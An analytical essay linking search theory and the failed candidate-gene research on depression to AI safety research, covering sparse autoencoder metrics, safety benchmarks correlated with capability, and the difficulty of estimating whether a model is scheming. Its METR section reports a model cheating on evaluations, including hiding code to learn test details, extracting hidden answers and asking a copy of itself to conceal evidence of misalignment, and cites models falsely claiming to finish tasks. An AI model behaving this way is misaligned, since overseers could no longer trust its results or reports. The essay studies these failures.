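Sonar operators hunting submarines can mistake wrecks, undersea mountains, whales and the bubble clouds that submarines release as decoys for a submarine, Dobbie (1974) wrote in *Search Procedures in the Presence of False Contacts*. Yet he noted that people had developed search theory and search plans almost entirely without explicitly considering false contacts.

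Dobbie credited Stone and Stanshine with the first serious attempt to account for false contacts. They assumed that false contacts come from real objects, which a searcher can mark after the first investigation to avoid repeating it. They then worked out the expected time to find the target for plans that don't change when the searcher finds a false target.

Dobbie thought this restriction could matter. In his 1973 paper, *Some Search Problems with False Contacts*, the searcher also investigates every contact, but the plan may depend on what has turned up so far. He showed that the best plan then generally depends on how many false targets the searcher has found, and possibly on where and when. For example, if a bay contains exactly three wrecks, each one the searcher finds leaves one fewer to waste time on.

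The exception is when false targets follow a Poisson distribution, which describes objects scattered independently and at random. Finding one then doesn't change the number to expect among the rest. For other distributions, Dobbie called the formulas difficult to write and more difficult to solve, and he outlined a procedure only for cases with a limit on the number of false targets.

In these models a false contact takes up time but never ends the search. Kalbaugh's 1993 paper *Optimal Search Density for a Stationary Target Among Stationary False Targets* drops that assumption. The searcher must decide at once whether each contact is the target, and must stop and commit to the first one judged to be. Each judgement is correct only with a given probability, false contacts follow a Poisson distribution, and the aim is to maximise the chance of finding the real target in a fixed time. Kalbaugh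 derived conditions that the best plan must meet and, for one particular case, an algorithm that finds a plan meeting them. The ten-year plans without checks pose a small version of the same problem.

Kress, Lin and Szechtman (2008), in *Optimal discrete search with imperfect specificity*, found a much simpler rule. They imagine a hostage in one of several city blocks. A sensor scans one block at a time, and when it reports a detection, a team on the ground goes there and searches the whole block without error. If the hostage isn't there, the searchers cross that block off. To minimise the expected time until they find the right block, they should always scan the one with the largest value of

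p·d / (c + q·C)

where p is the probability that the hostage is in the block, d is the chance that a scan detects a hostage who is there, c is the time a scan takes, q is the chance of a false alarm if the hostage is elsewhere, and C is the time the team needs to clear the block. The bottom of the fraction is the time that the searchers should expect to lose if they scan the wrong block. For very short scans, the rule leads to the same formula as the one for checks in the easy area.

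The rule becomes simpler in two extreme cases. If the team can check detections while the sensor keeps scanning, C is effectively zero and false alarms drop out of the rule. With equal scan times, the searchers should then follow the basic plan, which also gives them the best possible chance of success for any number of scans. If checks are so slow or dangerous that the first detection must be right, the rule becomes p·d/q, and scanning speed no longer matters. In the two-area example, this version puts the hard area first if that area yields fewer than about 0.09 false finds per researcher-year, a little under half the easy area's rate.

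The searchers also don't have to replan after every false alarm, which they generally must do in Dobbie's model. They learn nothing from a false alarm in one block about false alarms in the others, so they can set the order in advance and skip the blocks that the team has cleared.

The assumption that fits research least well is that the team never errs. Many search models leave out false finds altogether. For example, *Provable Methods for Searching with an Imperfect Sensor* (Chakraborty, Kasthurirangan and colleagues, 2024) defines a false-positive rate for its search robot but sets it to zero. Scientists check a find with another study, but that study has its own false-positive rate and may share the first study's flaws.

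### The candidate genes for depression

Studies of twins suggest that genetic differences account for about 37% of the variation in people's liability to depression. In the 1990s, researchers had no cheap way to scan the whole genome for these differences, so they picked candidate genes whose known biology made a link plausible. Their favourite was the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that carries the chemical messenger serotonin back into brain cells after its release. Common antidepressants act on the serotonin system, which *Influence of Life Stress on Depression* later called a "logical source of candidate genes". The gene also has a common variant, 5-HTTLPR, which comes in a short and a long version and was large enough to be fairly easy to measure.

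Early studies linked such variants to depression, but attempts to repeat them gave inconsistent results. In 2003, Avshalom Caspi and colleagues suggested in *Influence of Life Stress on Depression* that this was because earlier studies had ignored stress. Among 26-year-olds from Dunedin, New Zealand, they found that people with at least one short version were more likely to become depressed after stressful events than people with two long ones.

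By 2018, that paper had more than 8,000 citations. Caspi, Hariri and colleagues (2010) wrote that 5-HTTLPR had become the most studied genetic variant in psychiatry, psychology and neuroscience. The literature on candidate genes for depression and related traits eventually included thousands of analyses.

The studies were small. A review of 103 studies of candidate genes and environments from 2000 to 2009 found a median sample of 345 people. It also found that 96% of new claims were statistically significant, compared with 27% of replication attempts. A preference for publishing positive results probably explains part of that gap.

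Large studies later showed that the real effects are too weak for such a small sample to detect reliably. The strongest single variant known in 2018 changed the odds of depression by about 4%. Detecting an effect of that size 80% of the time takes about 34,100 people. A study with 345 people would detect it about 6% of the time, and would report an effect that doesn't exist 5% of the time. A positive result from such a study is therefore almost no evidence that the effect is real. If 10 in 1,000 hypotheses were true, about 1% of the finds would be real.

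Doubts about an interaction between 5-HTTLPR and stress grew as samples got larger. In *Arguable Assumptions, Debatable Conclusions*, Kaufman, Gelernter and colleagues (2009), including Caspi, disputed an unfavourable meta-analysis that had covered only a subset of the studies. A later meta-analysis by Culverhouse and colleagues combined 31 studies with 38,802 people and again found no interaction. In *5-HTTLPR × stress hypothesis*, Ancelin and Ryan (2017) called it the largest and most comprehensive study of the question, but still asked whether the debate was over.

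### The test by Border and colleagues

In 2019, Richard Border and colleagues tested the whole approach. They searched the literature from 1991 to 2016 and found 18 genes that at least ten studies had tested for a link to depression, whatever the result. For 16 of these, most studies had focused on one variant. Border's group registered its analyses in advance and used samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people, depending on the measure of depression. The eight measures of depression included lifetime diagnosis, current severity and number of episodes. The group also used five measures of adversity, including childhood abuse and poverty.

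Only one of the 16 variants passed the threshold for an effect of its own. That effect was tiny and appeared on only one of the eight measures, and more than a hundred tests can easily produce one such result by chance. No variant made a detectable difference to how people responded to adversity. Taken together, the 18 genes were no more strongly linked to depression than other genes. Border and colleagues concluded that the earlier positive findings were false.

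A failed replication doesn't always justify that conclusion. The same group also tested 16 of the strongest results from an earlier genome-wide study in separate data. Only three reached significance, about as many as expected, because the median chance of detecting them was 14%. The failures are therefore only weak evidence against those effects. The candidate-gene studies, however, had claimed effects large enough to show up in a few hundred people, and effects that large would almost certainly have been detected in samples of this size.

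### The defenders' reply

In a letter titled *Large Sample Sizes Cannot Compensate for Mismeasured Environments in Gene-by-Environment Research*, Vrshek-Schallhorn, Corneau and Starr (2019) argued that Border and colleagues had measured stress badly. Large studies use short questionnaires, while specialists prefer long interviews that establish what happened, when and how severe it was. By one estimate, questionnaires capture only 16% of the variance in the interview measures. Larger samples can average out random errors but not systematic ones. Vrshek-Schallhorn and colleagues also suggested that a variant could make people more sensitive to both good and bad surroundings. Its effects could then go in opposite directions and cancel out in a study that combines different kinds of stress.

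Border, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *Measurement Error Cannot Account for Failed Replications of Historic Candidate Gene-by-Environment Hypotheses*, answered with a simulation that put this much error into the measures of both stress and depression. Even then, they had a better than 90% chance of detecting an interaction that was modest by the standards of the earlier literature. Their crude measures had also been good enough to detect the effect of stress itself. Childhood trauma, for example, raised the odds of a depression diagnosis by about two thirds. Most patterns of opposite effects would still leave the variant with some overall effect. If the effects cancelled out exactly, depression would vary more among people with one version of the gene than among people with another, and the researchers found no sign of that.

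They seem to have the stronger argument. The defenders are right that a questionnaire is a poor record of someone's life, and nobody can rule out a small interaction that only careful interviews would reveal. But that would be a new hypothesis, and the old studies would not be evidence for it because they were too small to detect such an effect. Border and colleagues also point to a pattern in the defences. In the 1990s, researchers expected the variants to matter by themselves. Later they expected them to matter only in combination with stress, and finally only with particular kinds of stress that no large study had measured. Each change allowed researchers to keep defending the original find by making it harder to check.

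### What genome-wide studies have found since

Genome-wide studies test millions of variants instead of choosing candidates. To keep out chance results, researchers accept only variants with a p-value below 0.00000005, rather than the usual 0.05. Keeping 80% power at this lower threshold takes about five times as many people.

The Psychiatric Genomics Consortium's *Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations implicating cell types* (2025) compared 688,808 people with depression to more than four million without it. It found 697 associations in 635 regions of the genome, each with a very small effect. A score combining common variants explains up to 5.8% of the variation in liability to depression among people of European ancestry.

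The gene with the strongest evidence was DRD2, a dopamine receptor gene and one of the 18 old candidates that Border tested. The study linked 1,568 of 18,737 genes to depression in this analysis, so a random list of 18 would probably include one or two of them. But the chance that it would include the strongest is only about one in a thousand, which suggests that the choice of DRD2 was more than luck. The evidence for DRD2 isn't conclusive, because another method scored a neighbouring gene slightly higher. It also doesn't show that the earlier studies of DRD2 were right, since the variant they concentrated on had no clear effect in Border's test.

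The study also found that genes targeted by antidepressants were overrepresented among its associations, so the original reason for looking at such genes was sensible. There apparently was something to find there, but small studies couldn't distinguish it from noise. The area was hard to search, and it seemed easy because positive results came quickly, though many of them were false.

Border and colleagues call the candidate genes defensible targets given what people knew in the 1990s and early 2000s. Staying with them is much harder to defend. Genome-wide studies of depression had been making progress since 2013, yet candidate-gene research had not declined in popularity by 2016.

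## Which results in AI safety looked like progress and later did not?

Studies with larger samples eventually discredited most of the claims about candidate genes for depression. Alignment researchers can't wait for a similar test, because nobody can safely give a powerful AI system the chance to do serious harm just to see whether it does. Instead, they measure a proxy, which is a measurable stand-in for a goal that nobody can measure directly, and judge what the result implies. In the three cases below, a good result on a proxy looked like progress, or would have, until somebody ran another check.

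### Finding features inside a network

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers would like to read off from these numbers what the model is thinking about, but a single number often responds to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is superposition: the network gives each concept a direction in the space of activations, and it can fit in more concepts than it has numbers because only a few are active at once. If x is the list of activations at one point in a text, then

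x ≈ z₁·d₁ + z₂·d₂ + … + zₘ·dₘ

where each d is the direction of one feature, each z is the strength with which that feature is active, and nearly all the z's are zero.

A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns to decompose a language model's activations into features. Researchers record the activations on a large amount of text and train the autoencoder to rebuild them from as few active features as possible, without specifying which concepts to look for. In the original version, training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the feature activations. In 2023 researchers found features in small models that responded to DNA sequences or legal terms, and they soon applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

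An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to name, so language models name them. One model reads the passages in which a feature is most active and writes a description. Another reads the description and predicts where else the feature will be active. The more accurate the predictions, the higher the feature's interpretability score. High average scores seemed to show that autoencoders had found the concepts that the model under study uses.

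In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested the method on untrained networks. They took Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the parameters with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the resulting activations. For the largest model, the interpretability scores of the randomized versions overlapped with those of the trained version. However, the scores fell to nearly chance when the researchers replaced the model's representation of each word with fresh noise every time the word occurred.

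Heap and colleagues tentatively suggest that language already has the structure that the autoencoder is designed to detect. A word such as "serendipitous" is rare and has its own meaning, and a random network may preserve this pattern. The autoencoder can then find a clear feature for the word even though the network has learned nothing about it. In the later layers of trained networks, features responded to a wider range of words, while in random networks they responded to only one or a few. The score didn't capture this difference. Heap and colleagues therefore leave open whether autoencoders find anything of interest in trained models, and claim only that a high average score doesn't show that they do.

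In 2023 Bricken and colleagues had already compared trained and random networks with a single layer, and found that the scores clearly separated them. Heap's group also saw a gap in the smallest Pythia models, but it narrowed as the models grew. The score had passed this check on small networks and then failed it on larger ones, which is an awkward precedent for AI safety, because researchers have to test their methods on weaker systems than the ones they worry about.

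In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features so that they could count how many the autoencoders recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%. A researcher who measured only how well the autoencoders reproduced the activations could not have told that one had recovered about five times as many features as the others.

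They also trained autoencoders on a real language model while holding some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal autoencoders and 0.5 for guessing. On a test of whether people can use the features to edit one fact without disturbing others, the partly random ones scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72.

The claim that random baselines match trained autoencoders is somewhat too strong. The closest matches in reconstruction and editing came from a version that let each feature's direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves a lot of room for learning. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, reconstruction in one type of autoencoder fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and editing scores in another fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. The standard scores therefore reflect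 some learning, but an autoencoder can score well without having found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of the evaluation methods, not a verdict on autoencoders.

### Autoencoders on a practical task

An autoencoder could be useful even if nobody knows a model's true features. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who had invested heavily in the method, reported testing this. They reasoned that if it would ever help with ambitious goals, such as detecting a deceptive model, it should already make something possible that was hard without it.

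They chose the task of recognising when a user wants help with something harmful, even if the user disguises the request with a jailbreak, a text designed to trick the model into complying. They trained their classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources with unfamiliar jailbreaks. They compared these classifiers with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns one direction in the activations from labelled examples.

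The linear probe was almost perfect on the unfamiliar prompts, with a 0.999 chance of rating a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A classifier that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. One with about 20 features could, and it did well on new prompts of the same kind but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite because they expected a classifier with a few meaningful features to be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

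It is not clear why the autoencoders did worse. They had discarded some relevant information, since a linear probe trained on their reconstructions performed slightly worse than one trained on the original activations. But harmful intent may be a fuzzy concept that no small set of features captures, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would have done worse. Smith and colleagues found their result disheartening but not decisive by itself. Together with other groups' negative results, it persuaded them to give autoencoder research lower priority, and they speculated that the field had put too much effort into it.

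Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had a similar experience with sparse autoencoders, which at first seemed promising for finding accidental patterns and bad labels in datasets. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, they reported that simple methods achieved similar results. According to their blog post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, promising results misled them several times, and the advantage disappeared each time they tried hard to find a good competing method. They had wanted autoencoders to win. The promising numbers were correct, but they did not show the advantage over simpler tools that the researchers were looking for.

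### Safety benchmarks that measured general ability

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing AI models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether models score better on safety benchmarks merely because they are more capable. Its title refers to presenting improvements in capability as progress in safety.

They combined the results of 12 ability tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning, into one score. They used the first principal component, the weighted sum of the results that varies most between models, which captured about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, with the benchmarks scored so that higher means safer.

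| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Accurate answers about long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 0.33 |
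| Human Jailbreaks | Resistance to jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lack of knowledge that helps with biological weapons | −0.88 |

The ability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so the top four benchmarks in the table tracked general ability at least as closely as one ability test typically tracked another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to ability and computing power. Sycophancy and dangerous knowledge got worse as models became more capable.

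One of their examples shows exactly how ability gets into a safety score. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says that it is 70% sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, for which lower is better. For simple right-or-wrong predictions it splits into two parts:

Brier score = (calibration error)² + average of p · (1 − p)

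where p is the actual share of correct answers at each level of confidence. Suppose a model gives 60% of its answers correctly and always says that it is 60% sure. Its calibration is perfect, and its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Another model gives 90% correctly but always claims to be certain. Its calibration error is 0.1, so its score is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. The overconfident model wins easily because it knows more. Among the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while calibration error alone had one of 0.20.

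Work on the benchmarks at the top of the table may still have been useful, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users whatever the reason. Ren and colleagues accept that some of these benchmarks may capture a real safety property, but they argue that if larger models will acquire it anyway, safety researchers should work on something else. In terms of the search model, safety researchers add little by looking for something that other people's work is about to find.

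Their correlations also come from models ranging from half a billion to more than a hundred billion parameters. A wide range tends to raise correlations. The strongest models differ less, so among them a safety score could depend much more on how the developer trained the model. Comparing versions of the same model with and without a safety method would avoid the problem. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers have agreed on such rules before and then gradually stopped following them.

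Some newer tests are harder to pass through ability alone. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own 2026 reports on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases. Greater ability doesn't help a model solve an impossible task, so it can score well only by admitting that it can't solve the task. But a more capable model may be better at recognising that a task is impossible, so ability could still affect the score. OpenAI has added audits and monitoring of real use to its fixed tests, which avoids some of this problem.

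### One model with three time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures ability by time horizon. It gives a model more than 100 programming tasks, which take people from minutes to a day, and estimates the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported three very different horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Treatment of attempts in which the model cheated | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
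|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, code that GPT-5.6 Sol hid in its intermediate submissions revealed information about the tests METR would run on its final answer. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

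Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks of the same length, solves 4 honestly, cheats on 6 and fails 10. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if it counts as success and 29% if we leave out the six attempts. Which rate is right depends on what the model would have done if it couldn't cheat. Counting the attempts as failures assumes it would have solved none of the six tasks, and counting them as successes assumes it would have solved all of them. Leaving them out assumes it would have done as well on them as on the others, which is too generous if it cheats mainly when it is stuck.

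Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that a result of 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. If METR had scored only the final answers, the result would have looked like a huge increase in ability.

The usual method, which counts every attempt to cheat as a failure, can mislead in the other direction. METR wanted to know whether the model could fully automate AI research, which would be dangerous, and this method could make a capable model look safer than it is. METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond existing models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That judgement is reasonable, but it does not rest on the measurement METR had set out to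 make. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

METR was reassured that the cheating was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. But METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. In one of the incidents OpenAI had shared, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

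### Ten papers with one assumption in common

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that the difficulty in such cases is general. They consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to align their successors. Before deploying each new generation, researchers have to estimate the probability that it is scheming, which means strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They can't observe this directly, so they test how honestly a model answers, examine its activations or run experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the results reveal.

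The paper calls such judgements "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". They have no clear criteria for success, and people tend to get them wrong in the same direction, so adding reviewers doesn't cancel out the errors. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without evidence, in the aether, a medium supposed to carry light waves. Experiments and a new theory eventually corrected them, but it was safe for this to take decades.

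Researchers can also introduce errors when they combine individually sound results. In the paper's hypothetical example, ten studies each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and that theory is wrong, they can all be misleading.

The paper gives no numbers for this, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the model is scheming. A model that isn't scheming passes every study, and a scheming model passes each study half the time. If the studies are independent, a scheming model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, so after ten passes the chance that the model is scheming is about 1 in 4,100.

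Now suppose there is a 10% chance that an assumption behind all the studies is false, and that a scheming model would then pass every one of them. If the assumption is true, a scheming model passes each study 44.4% of the time. Its overall chance of passing any single study is still one half (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.444), so the reliability reported for each study is correct. But a scheming model's chance of passing all ten is now 10.03%, and after ten passes the chance that the model being tested is scheming is about 1 in 41. Anyone who treats the studies as independent will underestimate that chance by a factor of 100.

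| Studies passed | Chance of scheming if the studies are independent | Chance of scheming if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.45% |
| 20 | 0.00002% | 2.44% |

Ten more studies of the same kind would provide almost no further evidence, because a scheming model that has passed ten would almost certainly pass ten more. Testing the assumption would be far more useful. If a check lowered the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 1%, the chance of scheming after ten passes would fall to about 0.3%.

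Many papers on autoencoders shared the assumption that a good automated interpretability score was evidence that autoencoders had found meaningful features. When Heap and colleagues showed that random networks could get similar scores, that part of the evidence became weaker in all of those papers at once.

Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to get worse if AI agents do the research. Copies of the same model share training and therefore many mistakes, and they can produce more papers than people can carefully compare. Asking an agent to select a few key papers doesn't solve this, because people then have to trust the selection. They suggest borrowing methods from forecasting and from safety engineering, where analysts map how pieces of evidence depend on one another, although such a map helps only with dependencies that somebody has noticed.

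The argument shows that an assessment could be badly overconfident, but not how often this would happen. That depends on how likely research is to rely on a false assumption nobody has tested. If the probability is 10%, the effect is enormous, but at 0.01% it would hardly matter for ten studies. The paper doesn't estimate this probability, and doing so would be hard because the assumptions that matter most are the ones researchers haven't thought to question.

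### How good are the replies?

The most natural reply is that the field caught these errors itself. Google DeepMind's team published results against a method in which it had invested heavily, and METR noticed the cheating before anyone could rely on the larger number. Autoencoders became popular in 2023, and by 2025 researchers had published serious doubts about their scores. In research on candidate genes for depression, sixteen years passed between the most famous paper and a decisive test. By that standard, AI safety researchers check their work quickly.

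Researchers caught these errors quickly partly because they had something to compare the results with. Heap and colleagues knew that a random network had learned nothing, Smith and colleagues knew which prompts were harmful, and METR could read what the model had done. Nobody has a comparable way to check whether an advanced model is scheming. The field's record is good evidence that it will catch errors where it can check results this way, but it doesn't show how many errors remain where it can't.

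Another reply is that a method can fail at one job and be good at another. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that autoencoders may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. Google DeepMind's experiment offers some support. Among the autoencoder features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, the team found one that seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a classifier could have succeeded by detecting question marks. The team corrected the data, which also helped the linear probe that later beat the autoencoders.

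This resembles how defenders of candidate genes retreated to claims that were harder to check, but researchers can test what Peng and colleagues claim. They can plant an unexpected fault in a dataset or a model and compare how quickly people find it with and without an autoencoder. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also uncover accidental patterns, so the autoencoder's advantage isn't yet established. However, the linear probe was trained on labelled examples of its target, so its better performance is weak evidence about searches where nobody can provide such examples.

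Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded by changing how it chooses its work. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, proposes that researchers start from problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and measure progress on proxy tasks with objective results. It recommends trying simple methods first, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning, and developing complicated ones only when those fail. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes this as a shift away from the goal of reverse-engineering whole networks.

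The proposal deals well with the kind of false find that autoencoders produced. A method that has to beat a linear probe on a practical task can't succeed merely because its features have pleasing descriptions. The proposal also makes failure visible early, before hundreds of people have built on the method.

The proposal is weaker on the step from the task to the goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review of it, warns that the more researchers optimise a proxy task, the more likely the task is to stop representing what it was meant to. A critic commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that people can hardly ever say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. That is a fair objection to making every researcher justify their work by its performance on a task, but it doesn't help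 anyone tell a future Newton from someone whose finding is false. A field can let some people explore freely and still require a practical test before it adopts their methods widely.

A harder problem is that an objective task needs a known answer, so the proposal favours questions whose answers people can already check. Researchers can extend it to hidden goals by training a model to have one and testing which methods discover it, but they must assume that a goal which arises by accident would look much the same inside the model. Ten successful experiments that all depend on this assumption would leave the same kind of doubt as the ten papers, and only evidence about the assumption could reduce it.

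## What if too many people are searching the same place?

Even if every find is real and finds are worth the same everywhere, researchers can waste years on a search that others have nearly finished. In the two-area example, the marginal value of searching the easy area is 0.15 · exp(−0.5·z), where z is the total number of researcher-years spent there. The marginal value is therefore the same for a newcomer who arrives after others have spent five researcher-years there as for someone who has already searched there alone for five years.

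| Researcher-years already spent in the easy area | Marginal value there | Compared with an unsearched hard area (0.07) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | About twice as much |
| 1.5 | 0.071 | The same |
| 5 | 0.012 | About a sixth |
| 10 | 0.001 | About a 70th |
| 20 | 0.000007 | About a 10,000th |

An area is crowded when so much effort has already gone into it that further effort adds little. Researchers get through the easy area faster, which makes it a good place to start but also means it becomes crowded sooner. Five researcher-years use up 92% of what the easy area has to offer, compared with 39% for the hard area.

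A field's past success can hide overcrowding. Over the first five researcher-years, searching the easy area is worth 0.055 per year on average, more than four times its marginal value by the end. Someone who judges the easy area by that average will think it is still nearly as good as the hard area.

### When the calculation exaggerates

The ratio of 1 to 10,000 assumes a detection rate of 0.5, but in research this rate is a judgement. If 0.05 is just as likely, twenty years without a find may only mean that the object is harder to detect than people thought. The easy area's marginal value after twenty years is then 0.0028, about 1/25 of the hard area's.

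Newcomers may also bring different methods. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the usual methods can't detect the object in the easy area. After twenty years of searching, if the object is there, the usual methods almost certainly can't detect it. Somebody with a new method that works there at the usual rate of 0.5 would add 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.015 per year. That is about a fifth of the hard area's 0.07, but more than two thousand times what another person with the old methods would add. However, the new method has to succeed where the old ones fail, and a newcomer can easily overestimate how different it is.

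Replication is another exception. The formula gives no value to a second discovery of the same object, but when some discoveries are false, retesting them can be among the most useful work in a field. The number of people needed for replication depends on how many claims are worth checking.

Finally, some discoveries lead to others. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the easy area contains a long series of discoveries, each worth 1, and that otherwise it contains none. The first find shows that the series exists, which raises the value of another year there from at most 0.15 to 0.5. It may therefore be reasonable for many people to search a field that keeps producing new finds. This exception doesn't apply to a field where many people have searched and found nothing.

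### Why people do not move away

Researchers may stay in a crowded area because nobody publishes failed searches, retraining is expensive, or measurable progress earns them promotion. In *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, the economists Hoelzemann, Manso, Nagaraj and Tranchero use a model to show how searchers may stay even without these reasons, when they can switch projects freely and see all earlier results.

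Each project has a low, medium or high value, L, M or H. The searchers know the probabilities of these values, pₗ, pₘ and pₕ, but not which project has which value. They choose one after another, seeing which projects others have chosen but not the values of those projects. At the end of the first period, everyone learns the value of every project that anyone tried. They then choose again, and each receives the sum of the values from both periods. If several people choose the same project, each gets its full value.

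With no information at the start, all projects look alike, so the searchers spread out and learn as much as possible for the second period. But suppose they all know from the start that one particular project is medium. Trying an unknown project now has a cost, because its expected value may be less than M. The benefit is a chance of finding a high project and earning H instead of M in the second period. The searchers stick to the medium project if the cost exceeds the expected benefit:

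M − (pₗ·L + pₘ·M + pₕ·H) > pₕ·(H − M)

This choice can be best for each of them and still bad for the group. Without the information, each would have earned the value of a random project in the first period and of the best one in the second. The group is therefore worse off with the information if

2·M < (pₗ·L + pₘ·M + pₕ·H) + B

where B is the expected value of the best of A projects:

B = pₗ^A · L + ((1 − pₕ)^A − pₗ^A) · M + (1 − (1 − pₕ)^A) · H

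Known results hold a group back when both inequalities are true. The medium project must be good enough to keep each searcher from exploring, but not so good that the group would gain little by exploring.

### Five searchers and five projects

In the paper's example, five searchers choose among five projects, with possible values of 0, 6 and 15 and probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. With the other numbers fixed, the first inequality holds if the medium project is worth more than 5.45, and the second holds if it is worth less than 7.52, so a value of 6 satisfies both.

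An unknown project is worth 3.6 on average, so a searcher who tries one instead of the medium project gives up 2.4 on average. The 20% chance of earning 15 instead of 6 in the second period is worth only 1.8, so no searcher explores. However, finding a high project would benefit all five searchers, so that chance is worth 9 to the group, although the explorer would receive only a fifth of this benefit and bear the whole loss.

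| What the searchers know at the start | Expected payoff of the group | Chance of finding a high project |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about any project | 73 | 67% |
| Nothing, although one project is in fact medium | 77 | 59% |
| Which project is medium | 60 | 0% |

The paper compares the first and third rows. The second row is a fairer comparison, because learning that a project is medium also rules out that it is high. With the same set of projects, the information lowers the expected payoff from 77 to 60.

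The searchers completely stop exploring only because the game is so short. With a third period, a high project found in the first would yield its reward twice. Two of the five searchers would then explore at the start, with a 36% chance of success. People who expect to stay in a field long have more reason to explore it, although they still explore less than is best for the group.

Paying people to explore would also work. If a funder offered 1.5 to anyone who tried an unknown project in the original two-period game, four searchers would accept. The funder would pay 6, and the group would earn 17 more from its projects.

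### The experiment with hidden gems

The four economists tested the model in December 2024 with 180 students, who played 720 rounds in groups of five. Each of five mountains hid a topaz, a ruby or a diamond, with probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%. In some rounds, everyone could see at the start what one of the mountains contained.

The main results come from 480 rounds in which players could share a gem without loss. Groups that saw a ruby at the start earned about 5% less than groups that saw nothing. They earned about €5 more in the first period but €8 less in the second. When there was a diamond to find, groups that saw nothing always found it, while groups that saw a ruby found it 46% of the time. Seeing a ruby made a breakthrough 56 percentage points less likely, after adjusting for differences between sessions and payoffs. Seeing a topaz made no detectable difference.

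Participants explored more than the model predicts. Given the gems' values, players who cared only about their own expected earnings should never have passed up a visible ruby. Yet groups that saw one tried 45% of the other mountains. The least risk-averse players were the most willing to pass up the ruby. This suggests a group with some adventurous members would do better than the model implies, though still worse than if it had started with no information.

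### Early discoveries about disease genes

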